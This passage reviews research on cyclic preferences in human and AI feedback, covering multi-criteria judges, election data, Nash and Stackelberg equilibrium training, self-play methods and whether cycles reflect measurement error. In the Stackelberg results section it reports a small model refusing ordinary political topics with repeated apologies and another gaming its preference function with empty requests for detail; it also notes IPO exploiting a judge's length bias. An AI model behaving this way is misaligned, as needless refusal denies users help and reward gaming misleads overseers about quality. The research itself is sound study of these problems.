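| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If faster and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

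This number has the same weakness as the theorem about many responses. The search covered every trio of six measures and every trio of about 22 models, which gives up to 30,800 chances to find a cycle in each subject. Cycles were much less common when Gordienko and colleagues instead tested 198,702 particular sets of three to nine models and three to six measures. The majority of measures gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of these cases, compared with the 66.64% expected from random rankings.

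The cycles came mostly from measures that conflict with each other. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but it was consistent in only 80.84% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles were also more common with more models. With three measures, the ranking was consistent in 98% of cases for three models but only 80% for nine.

Gordienko and colleagues found more cycles when comparing seven machine-learning algorithms on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The algorithms could be ranked consistently on only 40 datasets. On 61, however, one algorithm beat all the others, so a user who needed only the best algorithm could usually have identified it.

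Whether a judge with several criteria produces cycles depends on how the judge combines them. Choosing the model that wins on more criteria ignores how large the differences are. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, although it is 25 percentage points less accurate. A judge who scored each model on every criterion and added up the scores would never produce a cycle, whatever the weights.

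AI judges don't seem to combine criteria consistently. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), which introduces PROSPER, a method for training a policy on several criteria at once, measures how often AI judges have intransitive preferences when they compare responses against a checklist. Asking the judge about each item separately, instead of the whole checklist, made intransitive preferences less common but did not eliminate them. Combining criteria therefore seems to cause some of the intransitivity, though perhaps not all of it.

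### Finer representations expose cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that whether a reward model encounters a cycle also depends on how well it can tell responses apart. The model first converts a response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the score from this list, so two responses with the same representation always get the same score.

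If the representation in the ankle example records only whether an answer is short, the reward model cannot distinguish A from C, because both are short. Against the long answer B, A gets two thirds of the votes and C gets one third, so short answers as a group get half, which is a tie in the reward model's data. If the representation also recorded whether the answer sends the user to a doctor, the model could distinguish all three answers, and the cycle would appear in its data.

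A reward model's excess loss is how much worse it predicts votes than a perfect predictor would. Dong and colleagues prove that this loss is the sum of two parts, embedding loss and agreement cost. Embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the representation doesn't capture. Agreement cost arises because no score fits the preferences among the responses that the representation does distinguish. For the ankle votes, the best possible score has an excess loss of 0.08 bits per comparison with either representation. This loss is all embedding loss with the coarse representation and all agreement cost with the fine one.

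They also prove a minimum for the agreement cost, and this result takes margins into account. It counts only cycles in which all three contests exceed a chosen margin, and the minimum grows with the square of that margin in log-odds. Many cycles that are close to 50–50 therefore need not cost much. This is more informative than Liu and colleagues' theorem, which treats a 51–49 cycle and a two-to-one cycle alike. (Dong and colleagues describe that theorem as a result about growing numbers of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.)

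In tests on people's joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became finer. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of fineness, and Dong and colleagues conclude that a finer representation can make a reward model worse.

Cycles alone cannot raise the total loss. If a finer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, as the theory assumes, the reward model can still give every response the same score as before, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any rise in total loss must come from the way the scores are fitted. A rising agreement cost is also not enough to show that majority cycles exist, because any departure from the Bradley-Terry formula adds to it. The finding does suggest that as reward models get better at telling responses apart, more of their remaining error will come from preferences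 that no score can fit.

### Condorcet winners in real votes

Real elections are a useful check on these models, because there are many of them and voters rank the options themselves. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average voters | Average options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% | 48,475 | 6 |
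| US elections | 538 | 99.63% | 70,794 | 5 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% | 5,125 | 7 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | 33 | 9 |

The averages for the online polls include only polls with a Condorcet winner. These polls came from a free website where anyone can set up a vote.

A vote can lack a Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others, because of a tie for first place rather than a cycle. Both US exceptions were cycles with very narrow margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with about 10,000 voters, the three leading candidates beat one another by 15, 73 and 225 votes. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the margins were 46, 299 and 557 votes.

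Two of the 14 Scottish exceptions appear to be ties. Todd and Volić applied minimax, a rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and it did not produce a single winner in these two elections either. That would leave at most 12 cycles at the top in 1,070 elections, or 1.1%.

Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles in the 5,884 online polls without a Condorcet winner. Ties are much more likely in small groups. If two options are equally popular, 32 voters will split exactly evenly 14% of the time, compared with about 1% for 5,000 voters.

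Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, give some idea of how many such cases are ties. They turned sports results, music charts and other published rankings into small elections with 30 votes and 15 candidates. Of these elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. In another 8%, at least one candidate lost to nobody but tied with somebody. In the remaining 6%, every candidate lost to some other candidate, which is possible only if there is a cycle. Ties therefore accounted for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner. If the online polls divided in the same way, about 11% would have had a cycle at the top, but this is a crude estimate, since sports results and music charts may be a poor guide to how people vote in polls.

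Boehmer and Schaar found the fewest Condorcet winners in elections that used criteria as voters. The criteria were twelve measures of quality of life, each used to rank cities. Only 37% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. Another 28% had only a tied one, and the remaining third or so had a cycle at the top. Like the results of Gordienko and colleagues, this suggests that competing criteria produce cycles much more often than voters in public elections do.

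Even when there is a Condorcet winner, lower-ranked options can form a cycle, which is enough to rule out a reward score that represents the group's preferences. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, looked for cycles that prevent a Condorcet winner and cycles below one. They used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates, and converted each person's ratings into a ranking. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had no Condorcet winner because of a cycle, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. They found cycles below a Condorcet winner in four elections.

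Their explanation is that political preferences are far from random. Suppose all parties and voters are on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers parties closer to their own position. The middle voter's favourite party then wins every head-to-head vote, and there are no cycles. Cycles are also less likely when preferences only roughly follow this pattern.

This guarantee fails when options differ in more than one respect. A Condorcet winner then exists only if voters' ideal positions balance around it in every direction, which is very unlikely. Otherwise, cycles can extend across the whole range of options. Responses from a language model differ in length, tone, caution and much else, and a developer can generate thousands of them, whereas the surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates. This argument is a better reason to expect cycles among AI responses than the Luce model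 is, because it applies to a whole population and not just a small panel. But we can't infer from it how large the margins would be. Parties also differ on more than one issue, yet cycles among them are very rare.

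## The case for training one policy toward an equilibrium

Even if preferences over AI responses contain cycles, developers may not need more than one model. No reward score can represent a cycle, but a single policy can give each response in the cycle some of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes keeping the single policy and replacing the reward score.

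### The best worst case

Their aim is a policy that is hard to beat. Let P(y ≻ y′ | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The preference for policy π over policy π′ averages this over prompts and over the responses that the two policies draw:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Training then looks for

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

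This is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as high as possible. It is the equilibrium policy described earlier, and its worst result is exactly one half.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. A model that always gives A loses 80% of comparisons with a rival that always gives C, and a model that always gives B or C has the same weakness. If the model instead gives each answer a third of the time, a rival that always gives C wins 80% of comparisons against A, 20% against B and 50% against C, which averages to 50%. The same is true of a rival that always gives A or B, or any mixture of the three, so no rival can beat the one-third mix more than half the time.

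If the majorities are only 52 to 48, a fixed answer still gets 48% of the votes against the rival that beats it. Mixing raises this worst case to 50%, a gain equal to each majority's two-point margin over 50%. When the contests are uneven, a fixed answer's worst case falls below 50% by the margin of its worst defeat. In the earlier example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, that is ten points for always giving A or C and forty for always giving B. Ignoring a cycle therefore never loses more than the largest margin, and it loses only the smallest if the developer picks the right answer. The loss can also be smaller than this worst case, since in an even cycle a fixed answer breaks even against a rival that mixes equally.

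An 80–20 cycle among three answers is also more extreme than people with consistent rankings could produce. Each of them can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200. The most lopsided even cycle is therefore two to one, as in the ankle votes. An 80–20 cycle would require at least 40% of people to have cyclic preferences themselves. (Cycles among more than three answers can be more lopsided.)

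### Lotteries in voting theory

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the objective to work on voting by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery. It uses voters' preferences to assign each candidate a probability, so that no other lottery beats it on average. The minimax rule that Todd and Volić applied to real elections uses a similar test but considers only single candidates.

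Dudík and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2015 as the "von Neumann winner", named after the mathematician whose minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. They were studying dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes only which one wins.

Maximal lotteries are attractive as a voting rule partly because combining two groups of voters with the same equilibrium leaves that equilibrium unchanged. Swamy and colleagues consider this useful for developers who reuse preference data.

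Adding copies of an answer doesn't change the total share the equilibrium policy gives it either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model produces many near-copies of the same answer, and that their number can change what a reward model learns. In the ankle example, A overtook C when half the candidates were long answers of type B. The equilibrium policy would still give B-type answers a third of the time in total, however many there were.

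### A preference model instead of a reward model

To find the equilibrium, a developer needs a prediction for every pair of responses. Munos and colleagues use a preference model, a network that reads the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that one is better. These probabilities don't have to fit a set of scores, so the model can represent a cycle.

A perfect preference model would return the same probability for a pair however often that pair appeared in the data. A reward model's scores depend on which responses the judges compared, so developers may have to retrain it when the policy starts to produce different responses. A preference model trained on limited data will also be less accurate on unfamiliar pairs, but Munos and colleagues expect it to be less sensitive than a reward model to which responses were compared. Developers could then keep one preference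 model and train it on more comparisons over several rounds.

They argue that the equilibrium also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. Suppose 34% of people share Ana's ranking of the ankle answers, and 33% each share Ben's and Chloe's. If the judges see every pair equally often, reward training without a KL penalty gives A every time. If Ben's ranking has the 34% instead, reward training gives B every time. The equilibrium policy barely changes, and it gives each answer between 32% and 34% of the time in both cases.

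This smoothness doesn't extend to preferences without a cycle. With only two answers, the equilibrium policy always gives the one that 51% of people prefer, and it switches entirely to the other if support falls to 49%.

Maximising a score can differ from maximising the chance of being preferred, even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. Suppose one policy's responses always score 0, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise. The second has a higher average score, 1.2, but loses 58% of comparisons with the first. The difference matters only if something, such as a KL penalty, stops the model from giving the best response every time.

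Munos and colleagues also include a KL penalty, which lowers each policy's payoff as it moves away from the reference policy and ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium. Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The blend multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities, π^(1−β) × π_ref^β, and rescales the results to sum to one. The opponent is the current policy when β = 0 and the reference policy when β = 1. Because the blend uses only these two policies, developers don't need to store a population of earlier opponents.

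### The summarisation experiment

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model reached 78% accuracy and the reward model 76%.

They then trained each policy for 10,000 steps and had a larger language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, compare the policies' summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each policy's summaries to those of the policy trained with ordinary RLHF.

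| Opponent during training | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| Current policy (β = 0) | 48.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference policy (β = 1) | 14.8% |

The sampling error is up to 2.3 percentage points. A little blending helped, but training only against the starting model did badly, perhaps because the policy learned to exploit that model's weaknesses.

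Munos and colleagues did not intend the experiment to show that either approach is better. The RLHF policy used a different trained judge and a stronger KL penalty, and 59.8% is the best result from several settings. The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles. The policy with β = 0.125 beat all thirteen other models. Three of the others beat one another in a circle, but each win was by about 51%, which is within the sampling error.

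### Why a model can be its own opponent

Swamy and colleagues prove that a developer can train toward an equilibrium with only one model, even though an equilibrium involves two players. Suppose two identical copies of a policy play against each other and learn by the same rule. Both have the same responses available, and one's gain is always the other's loss, so they face the same problem and make the same update. Because they remain identical after every step, the developer needs to train only one of them.

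In their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the model produces several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This reward is a Borda score, as in ordinary reward learning, but it is measured against the model's own current responses, so it changes as the model does. NVIDIA similarly compares every pair of a policy's responses.

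In the 80–20 cycle, suppose the model currently gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mixture:

- A wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 50%.
- B wins 0.6 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 38%.
- C wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 62%.

A standard update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its win rate), where η sets the step size, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With η = 1, A stays at 60%, B falls to 18% and C rises to 22%. No fixed set of scores could produce the right sequence of updates, because C's advantage lasts only while the model gives A a high probability. The theorem guarantees that the average of all the policies in such a run approaches an equilibrium, but not that the last policy does.

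Swamy and colleagues tested SPO without language models. In one experiment, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes. SPO found almost exactly the equilibrium probabilities. A method with a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model throughout training.

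In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and the judge preferred whichever final position lay a little further round a circle. In equilibrium, the robot would spread its final positions evenly around the circle. Instead, its final position moved continuously round the circle during training, covering all of it over time.

Giving up the reward model also had a drawback. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the judge's answers, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward-model method on some tasks. A reward model averages over many noisy comparisons, whereas their version of SPO used each comparison directly. A learned preference model might reduce this disadvantage, but they did not test one.

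### Applying the idea to language models

The multiplicative update is impractical for a language model, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over every possible response. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, avoid this sum in a separate method with almost the same name, abbreviated SPPO. For each sampled response, they train the new policy π to minimise

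[log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η(w − ½)]²,

where π_t is the current policy and w is the response's estimated win rate against that policy's responses. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. With η = 1, one that wins 70% should become 22% more likely, and one that wins 30% should become 18% less likely.

SPPO gives each response its own target. DPO controls only the gap between the winner and the loser, so it can widen that gap by making the loser less likely, without making the winner any more likely.

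Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in three rounds, using about 20,000 prompts per round. The current model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a small preference model called PairRM compared them. The researchers trained only on the responses with the highest and lowest average results. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 17.1% to 28.5%, and Llama-3-8B's from 22.9% to 38.8%. When the researchers instead trained Mistral-7B with repeated rounds of DPO on the same prompts, it reached at most 24.2%. Snorkel, an existing model made from Mistral-7B in the same way, reached 26.4%.

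This improvement probably did not come from handling cycles. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the two selected responses instead of all five, Mistral-7B still reached 28.3%. Two responses can't form a cycle, although the researchers still used all five to select the two.

The final SPPO model was not at an equilibrium either, since PairRM preferred the final model from another method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses. If so, SPPO may have done better on the benchmark partly because it stopped short of the equilibrium under PairRM, its own flawed judge.

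*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides training into large batches. In each round, the current model writes responses, a judge estimates their win rates, and training fits the next model's log-probability changes to the differences between those win rates, much as in DPO. The main benefit is simplicity, because each round is an ordinary fitting problem on a fixed dataset, which can also include responses from a stronger model.

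An exact update produces a policy that the judge prefers to the previous one at least half the time, which Rosset and colleagues call monotonic improvement. But when preferences are cyclic, beating the previous policy isn't necessarily progress, as with the agents that went from weak rock to weak paper and weak scissors.

Their practical version simplifies the method further by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality and treating each as a clear win, which makes it a form of repeated DPO. GPT-4 Turbo scored five responses from the model and one of its own on a six-point scale, and the researchers built the training pairs from those scores. Because each response had a single score, the pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle, even though the theory allows cyclic preferences.

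The method still worked well in training. Six rounds on about 600,000 prompts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 33.1%. (The abstract's figure of 7% for the starting model lacks this correction.) In a smaller test on 60,000 prompts, three rounds reached 22.6%, compared with 19.5% for DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to training on the model's own recent responses and learning from cases in which it beat its teacher. Both would help even if preferences were transitive.

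### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, also train a single model without a reward score, but they object to the randomness of the equilibrium. When no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy has to choose among answers at random, and with the ankle votes it is as random as possible. Two people who ask the same question may get different advice by chance, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where consistency and reliability matter.

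They propose a game with turns, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader gives an answer y, and a follower sees it before giving an answer y′. Without KL penalties, the objective is

max_π min_ω E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y drawn from π(· | x) and y′ from ω(· | x, y),

where π is the leader's policy and ω is the follower's. Since the follower sees the answer itself, the leader gains nothing from randomising. Its best choice is the answer whose worst defeat is smallest, just as in the minimax voting rule. The follower then gives whichever answer beats it by most.

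If 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 30% share Ben's, and 30% share Chloe's, then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The leader always gives A, and the follower replies with C. The equilibrium policy would give A 40% of the time, B 20%, and C 40%.

A fixed leader is more predictable, but it brings back the abrupt switch that Munos and colleagues criticised in reward models. If Ben's ranking becomes slightly more common than Ana's, the leader's answer changes from A to B. When the three rankings are equally common, all the answers are equally good choices for the leader.

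A follower can help users who ask for another answer. If the rankings are equally common, the equilibrium policy has a one-third chance of giving Ana her favourite on the first attempt, rising to 56% within two independent attempts and 70% within three. A follower responds to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, so she has a 67% chance of seeing her favourite within two attempts and is certain to see it within three. But any model that avoided repeating its earlier answers would do equally well, so the advantage in this example comes from having access to the previous answer rather than from knowing which answer beats it.

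### Results for Stackelberg learning

In practice, one model plays both roles. It answers the prompt as the leader, then receives its answer back with an instruction to improve it and responds as the follower.

To test this, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference function from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. They trained five reward models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with lower complexity and verbosity counting as better. The preference for one response over another was the share of the five criteria on which the first scored better. Voting across criteria tends to create cycles, and 57% of the test prompts had at least one cycle among 20 responses. Twenty responses contain 1,140 trios, so this figure alone doesn't mean that cycles were common.

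They compared the result with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that maximised the average of the five scores. The table shows how strongly the leader and follower were preferred on average, for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model.

| Parameters | Leader over Nash-MD | Follower over Nash-MD | Follower over leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
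| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

With the smallest model, the leader matched Nash-MD and the follower clearly beat it. With the larger models, the leader lost heavily to Nash-MD, and the follower needed a second attempt to match Nash-MD's first. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that different settings would narrow the gap between the leader and Nash-MD, though the follower might do worse, and that the leader in the largest model was still improving when training ended.

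Learning to revise seems to be a separate skill. At the smallest size, the follower's revisions of Nash-MD's answers won 60% of comparisons with the originals. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own answers, its revisions won only 49%.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, using a 70-billion-parameter AI judge in place of the five criteria. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On a test of following exact instructions, the leader improved on the starting model's 67.5%, scoring 71.7%, but the follower fell to 61.9%. They did not train a Nash-MD model at this size.

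Some of the smaller models scored well on the preference function without being useful. The smallest RLOO model repeatedly apologised for being unable to discuss politics. It did well on verbosity and complexity, but the helpfulness model rated its answers above the starting model's only 32% of the time. Avoiding a single reward score did not prevent this. With one setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stackelberg model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail, yet the preference function rated it above the starting model 85% of the time.

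## The case that apparent cycles are errors of measurement

Equilibrium training takes the judges' choices as given, so if some of them are mistakes, the equilibrium policy will reproduce them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers should ask whether people's answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

Cyclic data are different from cyclic values. Data are cyclic when the recorded choices favor response A over B, B over C, and C over A. A judge has cyclic values if they would still choose this way after noticing everything relevant and applying the same standard to every pair. Judges with consistent values can produce cyclic data, and in that case developers need better judgments rather than a new way of training.

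### Uneven attention

Xing explains how this can happen when judges have limited attention. In this model, the log-odds that a judge chooses response i over response j are

η + β × (R_i − R_j).

R is the value the judge would give each response after taking in everything relevant. β is the attention the judge gives to the difference, and it is never negative. η is a default lean towards one response because of its position, format or something else that catches the eye. Economists have a similar formula for a person who bears a cost for each unit of information, where β is one divided by that cost. Xing adopts the formula as a simplification and does not derive it from how people judge AI responses.

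If every pair gets the same attention and there are no defaults, the log-odds are proportional to the true differences, and Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. The example of a wrong ranking given earlier comes from varying the attention. Responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
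| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these log-odds. A's lead over C would have to be 2.4, the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, but it is 0.4.

Bradley-Terry fitting then gives compromise scores. If judges see the three pairs equally often, these scores predict the correct total of votes for each response. When log-odds are small, probability is nearly a straight-line function of the score gap, so we can approximate the fit by making each response's score gaps add up to its total log-odds. Let C's score be 0, A's x and B's y. Then (x − y) + x = 0.4 + 0.4 for A, and (y − x) + y = −0.4 + 2 for B. The solution is x = 1.07 and y = 1.33, which puts B above A. The exact fit gives 0.98 and 1.11, in the same order. B scores higher because it beats C so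 easily that its average vote share is 64%, compared with 60% for A.

Uneven attention alone can't produce a majority cycle. Since β is never negative, the majority always favours the better response unless a default favours the worse one. Defaults can produce a cycle on their own if they vary arbitrarily from pair to pair. But if they only reflect how much more polished one response is than another, a cycle also requires uneven attention. Suppose A is the best of three responses but the plainest, and C is the worst but the most polished, so that defaults favour B over A by 0.5, C over B by 0.5, and C over A by 1. Judges give the first two pairs an attention of 1, but they give the third only 0.25 because the flaw that separates C from A is hard to spot. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 62% of the votes. If the judges also gave the third pair an attention of 1, A would beat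 C with 73%, and scores would fit all three results exactly.

Those scores would still be biased towards polish. A perfectly consistent ranking can contain a steady bias, so the absence of cycles doesn't prove that judges are noticing what matters.

### Why more votes of the same kind do not help

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In the first kind, the responses are about equally good, and it matters little which one the model learns to give. In the second, one response is much better, but the judges miss the other's flaw, which might be a false claim in a fluent paragraph or a plan that causes harm later. In both cases, the votes split near 50–50 and a reward model gives the two responses similar scores.

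With unlimited votes, a developer would know the log-odds for each pair exactly, but not the true difference, attention and default that produced them. Log-odds of 0.4 in favour of A could come from a true difference of 2 with an attention of 0.2, or from a difference of 0.4 with an attention of 1. They could also arise when C is better by 1, if the attention is 0.2 and the default favours A by 0.6. Xing proves that suitable defaults can reconcile any set of votes with any true values. A preference model of the kind used in equilibrium training can represent the cycle in the votes, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the cycle is a mistake.

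Even when the developer knows how much attention each pair received and there are no defaults, low attention increases the number of votes needed to find out which response is better. For small differences, this number grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes. If a pair received no attention, no number of votes would be enough.

Measuring response times as well as choices might help. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits each), but the time people took carried 0.035 bits, because they averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. The same difference also moved one person's log-odds six times as much as another's. The bars contained nothing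 hidden, though, while an AI response can contain a false claim that a judge never notices. That judge may take just as long as one choosing between two equally good responses, so response times might not distinguish unnoticed errors from ties in AI feedback.

There is no direct evidence yet of how much inattention contributes to cycles in AI feedback. Xing finds a small cyclic part in people's votes on chatbots, but acknowledges that votes alone can't show its cause.

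### Tversky's gambles

Researchers who model cyclic preferences often appeal to psychology. Huang and colleagues, for example, cite Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) for the cyclic patterns they expect in human feedback. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about the experiment in that paper, and much of the argument is about whether the cycles were real.

Tversky used five gambles:

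| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky predicted that some people would ignore those differences and choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but would choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

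Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern then chose between every pair of options 20 times over five weeks. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight students formed a cycle, and Tversky judged the result statistically significant for five of them.

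The students were almost certain that their choices had been consistent. In a second experiment, about choosing college applicants, one participant who saw the record of his own cycles said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Yet he also thought the rule that had produced them was a reasonable way to choose.

A further comparison suggests that the cycles depended partly on what people could easily see. When Tversky gave 36 other students a short test, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did with gambles whose chances of winning were twice as far apart. The limited-attention account would predict this drop, although wider gaps also give people a better reason to choose by chance of winning.

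### Shifting but consistent rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a majority cycle in one person's repeated choices does not show that the person ever had cyclic preferences. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays her ranking is A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. The cycle appears only when the days are pooled, just as the cycle in the ankle vote appears only when the voters are pooled.

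Their test therefore checks whether any mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices. For three options, the percentages around the loop can't add up to more than 200, the same limit as for a group of consistent voters. The academic's total is exactly 200, so she passes. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% has a total of 210 and fails, even though their majority choices give the consistent ranking A, B, C. With up to five options, if the choices pass for every set of three, some mixture of rankings can produce them.

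Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that sampling noise could explain all but one of these cases. The first student, for example, chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%. These add up to 215%, but the excess was not significant with only 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students who had not been preselected. Only one student significantly exceeded the limit, in two of the three sets. Two of the 54 tests were therefore significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

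The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that broke the limit in simulations. But it can classify cyclic preferences as consistent. A person who used Tversky's rule, but through carelessness followed it only 65% of the time on each pair, would have a total of 195 and pass.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion using Tversky's data and four replications. It fits models in which people compare options one feature at a time, which can produce cycles. For two thirds of the participants for whom these models made a prediction, the best-fitting model had majority cycles. The paper also reports that earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications found strong evidence against mixtures of consistent rankings for about a quarter of participants. So the same kind of data looks mostly consistent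 when researchers test whether they can rule out consistency, but less so when they compare consistency with a specific alternative.

Choices alone may not show whether apparent cycles are real or errors of measurement. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that, when choices vary from one occasion to the next, a large class of models with cyclic preferences predicts the same behaviour as a model with consistent ones.

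### Cycles that noise cannot explain

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish real preferences from mistakes. People decide more slowly and make more mistakes when they value two options almost equally, so mistakes should tend to be slow. Suppose someone chooses x over y 60% of the time. Under the paper's test, this counts as a real preference only if x is also ahead among the choices made within one second, two seconds, and every other time limit. If x is behind at any limit, the test is inconclusive. A cycle counts as real only if every preference in it passes.

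One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials, but also chose the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the test. Another participant's choices also formed a majority cycle, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so noise might explain that cycle.

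Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, to check whether each person's preferences around closed loops of gambles were consistent or cyclic. The test could determine every preference in 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these loops, an average of 19% and 14% were cyclic. These confirmed cycles made up 19% and 40% of all the majority cycles in the choices, and the rest could be either real or noise.

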